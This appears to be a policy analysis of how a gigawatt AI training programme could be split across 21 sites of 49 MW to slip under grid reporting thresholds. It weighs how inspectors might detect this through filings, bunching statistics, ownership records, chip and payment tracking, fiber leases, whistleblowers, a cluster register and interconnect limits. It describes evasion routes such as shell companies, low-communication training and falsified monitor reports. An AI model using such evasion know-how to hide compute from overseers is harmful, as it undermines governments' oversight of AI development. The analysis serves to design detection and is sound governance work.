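Companies could resist a mandatory survey. Kearney reported for Reuters that EIA used emergency authority in 2024 to survey cryptocurrency miners, but the survey stopped after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive. The agency is introducing the data center surveys in phases this time.

The European Union's mandatory database already covers sites of this size, and operators report the owner's and operator's names along with the energy figures. European and national officials could therefore search for one owner's sites, but only after the sites had opened.

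### Putting the requests in one format

The same 49 MW site can appear under different numbers in different files. The utility might record the 49 MW that the customer wants to draw, an engineer might record two 50 MW transformers, and a European official would record about 36 MW of IT power. If the builder plans to start at 15 MW and grow, a forecaster might record only the first year's demand. The inspector would have to convert these figures to the same measure before comparing them with each other or with a threshold.

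The records also differ in what counts as one site. In a letter to Warren, EIA defines a data center facility broadly enough to include a separate part of a building, whereas ERCOT combines all the facilities at a site. Two tenants in one building could be two entries in EIA's records and one in ERCOT's. The regional grid operators' new rules will not settle such differences, because the six sets of proposals differ by region and, as Holland & Knight notes, do not create a national tariff for large loads.

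The inspector would also have to check for duplicates when merging the files. The local utility and the transmission owner may each have a file on the same load, and a customer may have applied to several utilities for a facility that it will build only once. Careless merging could make one site look like three with the same owner and design, which is the pattern the inspector is looking for. ERCOT's identification numbers prevent some of this for loads above 75 MW. Below that size, the inspector would have to compare addresses or map coordinates.

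### From applicant to owner

Each of the 21 applicants could be a separate project company, and a utility that does not ask for a parent's payment guarantee may never learn who the parent is. Engineers rarely need to know the parent company's name. ERCOT's (2025) standard form for engineering data on large loads has 69 numbered questions, many about motors, transformers and backup power. It has fields for the customer's contact name and address, but none for a parent company.

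Company registers help only in part, because most American states let a company register without naming the people or firms that ultimately own it. Congress created a federal duty to report owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. An inspector without ownership information might look for shared addresses or signatories, but these can mislead. One registration agent may provide the address for thousands of unrelated companies, and competitors may hire the same consultant to file their requests.

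The simplest way to learn who owns a site is to ask, as Texas has done on a large scale. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections for data centers until the state had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes a survey of more than 250 questions, with a section on ownership and controlling interests. The survey went to 247 large projects of at least 75 MW and 214 medium ones of 25 to 75 MW, so a 49 MW site in the queue would have had to answer.

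If all 21 sites were in Texas and the builder answered fully, ERCOT would have 21 forms listing the same controlling owner and could add up their loads to get 1,029 MW. But the governor's letter did not specify how much detail on corporate structure the state wanted, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). A company might satisfy the request by naming only its immediate owner, and 21 project companies could each have a different one.

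The state has some power to make companies answer, because under the governor's directive a project that fails to comply "must be denied" a connection. However, a spokesman for the utility commission said earlier that the commission would deal with such projects case by case. By November 5, 93% of companies had answered (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). At that rate, one or two of the 21 sites would be missing on average, and the rest would still total more than 900 MW.

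An outside inspector would not see those forms. ERCOT keeps individual answers confidential and may publish only combined figures, and its findings go to the state's regulators, governor and lawmakers. The audit covers projects that were in the queue in 2026, so a company that applied in 2027 would face the same questions only if Texas repeated the survey or made it permanent. Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, expected developers to object to the 2026 survey's questions on finances and ownership as intrusive.

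### The Texas duty to disclose other requests

Texas also has a permanent disclosure rule in Senate Bill 6, which requires a large customer to tell its utility about similar requests elsewhere. The legislature wrote the rule to find out how much of the queue consisted of the same projects filed several times, although at first sight it also seems suited to finding a divided programme.

A House version of the bill, published by the Texas Legislature, requires a customer to disclose a "substantially similar request" elsewhere in the state if its approval would lead to "materially changing, delaying, or withdrawing" the current request. Suppose a company asks for 80 MW in Dallas and 80 MW in Houston but will build only one data center. Approval in Houston would end the Dallas project, so the company has to disclose the Houston request in its Dallas filing. If it intends to build both, approval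 in Houston doesn't affect the Dallas request, and the company probably has nothing to disclose. A builder splitting its load wants every site, so it would usually fall into this second category. The duty could still apply if approval of one site led the builder to shrink another.

An earlier Senate version of the Texas law covered similar requests "inside or outside this state". The law as passed, described in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* (Moore, 2025), covers only projects in Texas, so a company does not have to disclose a second request in Oklahoma.

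It is harder to tell whether the duty covers affiliates. The House text refers only to the customer, and a company set up for one site could argue that it has no other requests. Boldt reads the utility commission's March 2026 draft rule as covering parallel requests by the same company or its affiliates. Under that reading, a developer could not avoid the duty just by setting up a second company. But the commission changed its draft before DiGangi reported the final vote in September, and customers must follow the adopted version.

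| Applicant in Texas | Must it disclose the other request? |
|---|---|
| 80 MW, with an alternative site elsewhere in Texas | Yes |
| 80 MW, with an alternative site in Oklahoma | No |
| 80 MW, with a second Texas site that it also intends to build | Probably not |
| 80 MW, with an alternative filed by an affiliate | Yes under the March draft, as Boldt reads it; the House text does not mention affiliates |
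| 49 MW, with 20 other sites | No, because it is below 75 MW |

The interconnection rule does not cover the 49 MW applicant, but a separate rule on load forecasts might reach some smaller customers. In slides from October 2025, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) listed disclosure of duplicate requests among the evidence that could support including a load in ERCOT's forecast. The commission's purpose there was to remove "phantom" load, which does not include 21 sites that the builder intends to use.

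A disclosure may also contain too little detail to match it with another filing. Moore explains that the customer may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details of its alternative projects. A utility that learns of an unnamed alternative somewhere in Texas can treat the request as less certain, but cannot find the matching filing. The House text also required the commission to restrict how utilities share what customers disclose. Utilities can pass project information to ERCOT, and the law exempts that information from public-records requests. ERCOT is therefore the only organization well placed to compare disclosures from different utilities.

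### Grouping by timing, design and supplier

An inspector who doesn't know the owners can still look for requests that resemble each other. A builder who orders 5,250 identical racks has good reason to use one building design 21 times, with the same transformers, cooling system and backup power, and would probably want the sites ready at about the same time.

ERCOT's engineering form would be useful for this kind of comparison. The customer gives a monthly or yearly growth schedule, describes the cooling, and states what percentage of the load is computers. If the utility needs a study of electrical oscillations, the customer also names the manufacturer and model of the power supplies. Two questions bear more directly on multi-site training, one about how much computing the customer could transfer to a data center outside ERCOT if the site lost power, and the other about how far and how fast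 machine learning will make the load rise and fall. If 21 customers all expected a dip every 5 seconds, the inspector would have good reason to suspect that they were training one model. The clue would be weaker if the sites exchanged data while they computed, because the load would be steadier.

Chance resemblances are a serious problem, though, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of filings. Suppose the inspector has 1,000 small requests, 21 of them from one programme. They make 499,500 pairs, of which only 210 are within the programme. The other 499,290 will include many coincidences. With some invented rates:

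- If 5% of unrelated pairs have the same basic design, about 25,000 of them match.
- If 10% of those also want power in the same three months, about 2,500 remain.
- If 20% of those also use the same main supplier, about 500 remain.

Even if all 210 genuine pairs passed every test, they would be only about 30% of the matches. But each of the programme's 21 requests would match all 20 others, while requests would have only about one accidental match each on average. An inspector could therefore pick out the programme fairly easily by looking for dense groups of matches instead of single pairs.

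This works only if the coincidences are scattered, but they would often cluster. A colocation company may put up the same building in 15 cities and rent each to a different customer, producing a dense group of sites that share an owner but not a training run. Nvidia's racks need liquid cooling whoever buys them, and most buyers choose from a short list of equipment makers. Long waits for transformers could also push unrelated projects toward the same supplier and delivery date.

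| Step | Records that exist | Who can see them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Utility files, load forecasts, Texas audit survey | Each utility; the regional operator for some loads; ERCOT for the audit | A national list of requests below the thresholds |
| Put in one format | ERCOT identification numbers; EU database entries | ERCOT; European and national officials | A shared identifier and one measure of size |
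| Match to owners | Payment guarantees, company registers, ownership answers in the Texas audit | The utility; partly the public; ERCOT | A duty to name the ultimate parent |
| Group | Growth schedules, equipment data, supplier names | The utility and sometimes the regional operator | Knowledge of which designs are standard in the industry |
| Flag | Results of the earlier steps | Whoever combined the files | A measured error rate |

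### An excess just below the threshold

An inspector could also look at the sizes of all the requests without trying to match them. If applicants respond to a 50 MW threshold, there should be more requests just below it than otherwise expected. Economists call this pattern bunching, and they developed the method of analysing it to study how people adjust their income around tax bracket thresholds.

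To estimate how many requests to expect between 49 and 50 MW, the inspector counts the requests in each 1 MW band, draws a smooth curve through the bands well above and well below 50 MW, and reads off the curve's value for the 49 to 50 band. Suppose the curve gives 20 requests and the files contain 45. If requests arrive independently, a count that averages 20 typically varies by about 4.5 (√20). The excess of 25 is more than five times that, and the probability of seeing 45 or more by chance is roughly one in a million.

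The 45 requests just below the 50 MW threshold include a clear excess of 25, but this shows only that applicants respond to the threshold. The excess could come from 25 separate companies that each need 50 MW and lose almost nothing by asking for 49.9, or from 21 sites of one divided programme and four other companies. The method also cannot identify which 25 of the 45 requests are the extra ones.

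The number of requests at each size above 50 MW can help separate these explanations. If companies trimmed their requests slightly, the first few bands above 50 MW should together have about 25 fewer requests than expected. If someone divided a gigawatt request, one request would be missing from the top of the range, and the total number of requests would rise by 20. One missing gigawatt request would be impossible to notice in a market where large requests come and go every month. A shortage just above 50 MW would be easier to see and would point toward trimming.

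Equipment could also explain an excess of filings just below a threshold, since transformers come in standard sizes and a developer may sell a building of 48 or 49 MW as a standard product. To test this, the inspector could compare regions. An excess at 49 MW in places with a 50 MW threshold, and at 74 MW in Texas, would suggest that the rules were responsible, whereas an excess at 49 MW everywhere would suggest that the equipment was. The inspector could also compare filings from before and after a threshold took effect.

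In a precedent from energy regulation, utilities said that developers had divided wind projects to stay within PURPA's 80 MW limit. The connection between the plants could be obvious in those cases, and the dispute was over whether the rules should take it into account.

For data centers, the published Texas totals are too coarse to test for bunching just under 75 MW. The 157 medium loads in Walton's report average about 56 MW, a little above the middle of the 25–75 MW range. That average could come from loads spread across the whole range, with somewhat more large ones than small ones, or from a group with half the loads just under 75 MW and the rest near 37 MW. ERCOT could check using the individual sizes in its files.

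### How many of the flags would be right

Any screen that combines these clues will miss some of the programme's sites and flag some unrelated ones. Suppose it catches 80% of the programme's requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 1,000 small requests with 21 from one programme:

- It flags 0.80 × 21, or about 17, of the programme's requests.
- It flags 0.05 × 979, or about 49, of the others.
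- Of the 66 flags, about 26% are correct.

Before the screen, a request picked at random had a 2% chance of belonging to the programme. A flagged request has about a 25% chance, which is high enough to justify asking for more information but far too low to justify an accusation. The result depends heavily on how many requests the inspector starts with. The smallest pool in the table has as many requests as the Texas survey had medium projects, and is assumed to include all 21 sites.

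| Requests in the pool | Programme sites flagged | Other requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 | 17 | 10 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 499 | 3% |

A national search covers more of a widely spread programme than a regional one does, but it also brings in many more unrelated requests, so it is not necessarily better.

A second check would remove most of the false flags. If the inspector asked all 66 applicants for their ownership records, and this check had the same error rates as the first, about 13 of the programme's sites and 2 or 3 others would remain flagged, so roughly 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. Both checks would probably flag a colocation company with a standard design and a single parent company, even if its customers had no connection to each other.

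The number of flags is also weak evidence of whether a divided programme exists. In a pool of 1,000 unrelated requests, the same screen would flag 50. The difference between 50 and 66 is meaningful only if the inspector knows the 5% error rate precisely, because a rate of 7% would produce 70 flags without any programme. To measure the rate, someone would have to run the screen on requests whose owners and purposes were already known. The answers to the Texas audit might work for this, if the state allowed it.

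### Tying sites to one owner

Ownership links are stronger evidence than similar designs, and the inspector does not need to find all of them. Suppose each of the 21 sites independently has a 10% chance of being traceable to the real owner, perhaps through a guarantee or a careless signature. The chance that none is traceable is 0.9²¹, or 10.9%, and the chance that exactly one is traceable is 21 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or 25.5%. The inspector therefore has about a 64% chance of being able to trace at least two sites to the same owner.

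However, two sites total only 98 MW, and many companies have two data centers. Four sites would total 196 MW, which is more notable but still less than a fifth of the programme.

| Chance of tracing each site | Average number traced | At least two | At least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 28% | 2% |
| 10% | 2 | 64% | 15% |
| 30% | 6 | 99% | 91% |

Modest improvements in the records would help the inspector find many more sites. If a common application form raised the chance from 10% to 30%, the inspector would very probably find four or more sites, instead of probably finding two. The average would be six sites, totalling about 300 MW.

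The chances of tracing each site are probably not independent, because one builder makes the decisions for all of them. The same lawyers may set up all 21 companies, and the same lender may require the same guarantee from each. In the extreme case, the inspector can trace either every site or none. If the chance of tracing them is still 10%, the probability of finding at least two sites falls from 64% to 10%, but an inspector who succeeds finds the full 1,029 MW. In an intermediate case, seven states have three sites each, and each state's rules make either all three traceable or none. With a 10% chance in each state, the probability of finding at least one group of three is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

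Finding some sites can also make the others easier to find. Once the inspector has traced two sites to a parent company, they can search the remaining files for its name, bank and usual contractors. The 10% applies to an inspector who starts with no leads, so the chance for the third site should be a good deal higher.

### Why banks are better at this

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to divide a transaction to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. A bank must also combine a customer's smaller cash transactions if it knows that they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

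This aggregation has the same weakness as a utility's. Someone can deposit a total of $104,500 by taking $9,500 to each of eleven banks on different days, and none of the banks has to file the ordinary report. But a bank must also report suspected structuring, even when the amounts are below $10,000. Both kinds of report go to one office, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The reports normally include the customer's name and taxpayer number, which an investigator can use to match reports from all eleven banks to the same customer.

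Utilities have no equivalent duty. An engineer who noticed that four applicants had submitted identical drawings would have no reason to report it and no agency to contact. The applicants would usually have broken no law, since existing rules against splitting apply only to particular utilities or locations. EIA's planned mandatory survey could come closest to collecting this information nationally if companies had to list all their sites and name their parent companies. Even then, a survey of energy use would cover the sites only once they were running, and EIA may not be allowed to share answers collected for statistics with inspectors.

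A grid screen would also flag some applicants who had done nothing wrong, as bank screening has done with depositors. Small businesses sometimes deposit just under $10,000 for ordinary reasons, such as an insurance policy that covers only that much cash in the shop. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from some of them based only on their deposit patterns. After public criticism, it announced in 2014 that it would generally stop doing so when the money came from a legal source. A data center builder who asks for 49 MW because the local line has 49 MW to spare could be wrongly suspected in the same way.

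Data center inspectors have one advantage over bank investigators, which is time. Cash can be gone within days of the deposit, but a 49 MW site takes more than a year to build and then stays where it is, so inspectors would have plenty of time to visit every address on a list of 66 flagged requests.

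## Evidence beyond grid filings and the design of international rules

A builder can divide a gigawatt into grid requests that each look ordinary, but the programme still needs the same number of chips, costs at least as much and employs at least as many people. The example programme needs 378,000 chips and about $25 billion for buildings and racks, whether it is on one campus or at 21 sites. Chip and payment records can show the total more directly than grid filings, because a few suppliers and lenders deal with most of the programme. Evidence from fiber, inspections and whistleblowers depends more on the number of sites.

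### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking AI chips rather than data centers, partly because of multi-site training. Its example divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little for power monitoring to detect. According to the report, a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site, and it could easily afford a divided run that cost 30% more than a centralized one.

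Chips are easiest to count when they are new. Fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through sale and installation. Splitting a programme across several sites would then give them more delivery addresses to check but would not change the total number of chips.

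Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect much of the remainder can be traced too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The 1 GW programme would need more than a third of those million chips, or nearly all of them if they were no faster than H100s. A secret programme of this size would therefore be hard to supply, but the records do not rule it out.

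Smuggling makes the limit less certain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.

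Data centers contain many specialized parts besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using documents from the suppliers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that governments use customs data to track some of these parts across borders. A manufacturer that received one order for 21 identical cooling systems would know more about the programme than any of the utilities.

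Sales records show who owns enough chips to run a large programme but not who is running one, because a cloud company may own 378,000 chips and rent them to hundreds of customers.

### Payments and rented computing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a covert AI project might leave "a substantial money trail" and estimates that governments could use financial intelligence within a year. Investigators would look for purchases of chips, data center components and raw materials. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds chip rentals and hiring to the list.

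Each of the 21 sites costs about $1.2 billion, so the programme's payments remain large even when it is divided. Dividing it also creates more contracts, contractors and possibly companies, each with its own accounts. Investigators have more places to find a lead, but more work to do to connect the accounts. Financial evidence probably becomes somewhat stronger for a government that can demand bank and ownership records, and weaker for an outsider who sees only company names.

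A developer can also rent the machines instead of building them, and the term "compute structuring" comes from this rental setting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that customers might divide a large project into pieces below a reporting threshold, as some bank customers divide deposits. Its proposed scheme would make cloud companies verify their large customers' identities. Shell companies could still hide a customer's ultimate owner, and American antitrust law may restrict how much competing providers can tell each other.

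According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a provider that rents out all the machines can detect a divided run fairly easily, because it sees the customer's activity in all its data centers. If several providers each rent out a part, none of them sees the total unless they combine their data. However, the paper considers it very hard to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, and harder still to use them all without anyone noticing. In the example, ten equal contracts would each cover about 95,500 H100-equivalents, or two of the 49 MW sites, and few providers could overlook a customer of that size.

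Providers already hold much of the necessary information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable today because they include chip-hours, chip types and network use. These records do not cover machines that a developer owns, and nobody adds them up across providers. Software can also recognize AI training from signals such as power and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in tests where the customer was not trying to deceive it. Accuracy falls when several providers each host part of a run. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

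Executive Order 14110, issued in the United States in 2023, had the same weakness as the grid thresholds. It required reports about clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. One 49 MW site reaches 9 × 10¹⁹ at 8-bit precision, just under the limit, but the 21 sites together reach about 19 times the limit. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

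### Fiber, inspections and people who know

Fiber can be strong evidence that two sites work together, which chips and payments often cannot show. A lease for a dedicated line normally records both ends, so if the sites are connected in a ring, the leases for each site identify its two neighbors. More sites require more links and leases, and Transformer argues that a builder with many small sites would need so much fiber construction that it would be easy to track. That is probably true for the 23-trillion-parameter model, which needs about 30 fiber pairs on every link. The argument is less convincing for the trillion-parameter model, which needs only two, and low-communication training could work over an ordinary business connection. A lack of fiber evidence therefore does little to rule out that sites are working together.

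Splitting a programme across several sites makes inspectors more likely to find part of it but less likely to find all of it. Suppose they visit a random tenth of all the sites that could hold AI chips. If the programme is on a single campus, they have a 10% chance of visiting it. If it is spread across 21 sites, the chance of visiting at least one is 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%, but on average they visit only two. How much they learn depends on whether the network equipment and records at those sites lead them to the others.

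Splitting the load across several sites also increases the number of people who could report an undeclared site. Suppose everyone who knows that a site is undeclared has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people on one campus, the chance of at least one report is about 18%. With 50 at each of 21 sites, or 1,050 in total, it is about 65%. But most of them would know only about their own site. The group that knows the sites form one programme could be as small as it would be for a single campus.

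Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as equally useful for clusters of every size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but power monitoring as useful only from 10,000 upward. However, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that rewards for whistleblowers may not be enough if a determined state physically or digitally stops employees from contacting inspectors. Employees also need a violation to report, and a company that trains a model at 21 sites in the United States today may not be committing one.

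| Evidence | Effect of dividing the programme | Can it link the sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Equally strong for the total, weaker for locations | Yes, if they name the real buyer |
| Payments | More leads, but more accounts to connect | Yes, if investigators can reach a common source |
| Dedicated fiber | Stronger with more links, unless slow connections are enough | Yes, because a lease names both ends |
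| Inspections | More likely to reach one site, harder to cover all | Sometimes, through network equipment and records |
| Whistleblowers | More people know about a site | Only if they know about the other sites |

### Does multi-site training weaken governance?

Many proposals for governing AI assume that a frontier training run needs a large, conspicuous facility and that a regulator can measure its computing. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training undermines both assumptions. The reduced traffic between sites gives inspectors fewer clues, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise what remains. Separate cloud providers will not notice a divided run unless they share information, and work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly to fill that gap.

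They also worry about "shutdownability", a government's ability to stop a model's training or use in an emergency. In a fully decentralised network, volunteers would run the machines and nobody could switch them all off. In the 1 GW programme, one builder controls every site, so a government that identified the builder could order it to stop.

The opposing case, which Transformer attributes to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, is that governments can track the companies that own the computing. Only about a dozen companies have enough for a frontier model, even counting all their sites. A government can follow their chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Future models will need about ten times as much computing, which makes a secret programme even harder to supply. Kryś and colleagues accept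 part of this argument, since they expect the largest companies to stay in the lead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is dividing the computing. Heim and Pilz's argument is strong for companies that buy chips openly, publish accounts and answer to a government. If such a company built the 1 GW programme, a regulator could learn who owned the chips without examining any grid request. The argument is weaker for a state that can order its own utilities and banks to keep quiet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is mainly about states, which is why it treats small sites as a serious concern.

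It also matters whether the aim is to monitor the frontier or to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability. The frontier will probably stay expensive, but Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If chips also become 1.6 times as efficient each year, the power needed falls almost fivefold a year. After two years, a model that once needed all 21 sites could be trained at one of them, using about 45 MW. Either trend could stop, but if both continued, the number of possible owners would rise much faster than the argument about a dozen companies implies.

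Transformer notes that reinforcement learning's lighter traffic might remove the need for large facilities and new fiber. This would weaken the case for watching construction sites more than the case for tracking chips and their owners, because the total number of chips would not fall.

### A register of clusters above 16 H100s

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would put this into practice with very small thresholds. The United States and China would lead it, although neither government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. Its training limits are:

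- Runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

At 8 bits and half of full speed, one 49 MW site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours.

To enforce these limits, countries would register every "covered chip cluster", a group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. They would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities open to inspection. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at 8-bit precision and half of full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

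The definition's aggregation rule is much broader than the ones utilities use. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 Gbps, or if they are networked to work on the same task. The last condition applies at any distance and across any number of owners, so all 21 sites would be one cluster. Even without that condition, each rack at these sites would need registration by itself, because it has the computing capacity of about 180 H100s.

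Scher and colleagues would also bar countries from breaking up a cluster to avoid the threshold or keeping chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. If inspectors could not cope, they could require a country to consolidate its chips in fewer facilities. A grid operator has no comparable power to make a customer combine its sites.

In April 2026, MIRI acknowledged a weakness in the original definition. A network of very small clusters was already illegal, but an inspector who found one cluster might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would have to register. Each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller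 model or more sites working together. The new limit matters most for chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many separate locations. Technicians would have to visit each of tens of thousands of locations, and MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that none would report it. The cost and location estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales, so they are less certain than the direction of the effect. The draft agreement now includes the memory limit.

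Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training could let developers reach frontier scale without large facilities. The paper recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and limits on both memory and computing.

### What grid filings can still do

A cluster at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s is far too small to fall under any grid rule. It would draw about 19 kW, based on the 1.2 kW per chip, including other equipment, implied by the 6 MW example. Many fast chargers for electric cars draw more. A 20 MW threshold is about 1,000 times higher, FERC's 50 MW about 2,600 times and the 75 MW in Texas about 3,900 times. Even the European reporting threshold of 500 kW is about 26 times higher. Lowering the grid thresholds to 19 kW would mostly bring in shops, workshops and small offices.

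Finding such clusters would depend on sales records, interviews and reports from people who had seen them. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 H100s to be easy to find and those of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite hard to find. Their limit of 16 H100s is therefore partly a compromise between what might be dangerous and what inspectors might be able to enforce.

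Grid filings are much more useful for sites like the ones in the example. Each has about 45,500 H100-equivalents, well above the 10,000 at which Scher and colleagues think power monitoring works. A register would also simplify the inspector's task. The inspector would only have to compare the utility's list of large customers with the declared facilities and visit any customer sites that might contain undeclared AI chips, rather than show that 21 lawful sites belong together. A single undeclared 49 MW site would be a violation even if the inspector never found the other 20.

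This check would still produce many false leads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to uses other than AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might need to visit aluminum smelters, which use as much power as a large data center, to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training. But electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments may be more willing to share it.

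Filings would also miss sites that never asked for a new connection. Around 2023, the world already had about 500 data centers with more than 10 MW, and an owner could replace ordinary servers in one of them with AI chips without needing more power. A state might also supply a site from its own generators.

A treaty that relied on filings would need a lower threshold than American regulators have proposed. At the example's efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 11 MW, so a rule requiring utilities to report data centers above 10 MW would cover them, but a 50 MW rule would not. The threshold would also have to fall as chips improved. If their energy efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 each year, the same computing would need about 1 MW after five years.

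### Limiting the links between chips

After locating the chips, inspectors still have to check what the chips are doing. One proposal is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. This would hinder pretraining across the groups but still let each group serve users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else.

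Training produces far more traffic between machines than serving users does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that each machine in a conventional training run of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, exchanges about 100 gigabytes a second with the others. Serving users takes about 1 megabyte a second. They built a small version of the system on two machines with two chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes a second, so they set the limit at 1 megabyte a second.

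The obvious objection is low-communication training, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested using DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange was still at least 150 times the limit, and the monitor detected it. Under a strict limit of 1 megabyte a second, a 4-bit update for the example's trillion-parameter model would take almost six days to send. However, better methods might need far less data, and the test used four chips training small models, which is weak evidence about a large data center.

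The prototype also runs on software that the chips' owner controls, so the owner could falsify its reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions tamper-detecting monitors that could be added to existing machines, but these would measure only the amount and timing of the traffic, not what the chips are computing. This limitation matters most for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of a model producing answers. A limit loose enough to let a company serve its users may also allow much of this training, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether such a limit could stop a developer from using it to make a model significantly more capable.
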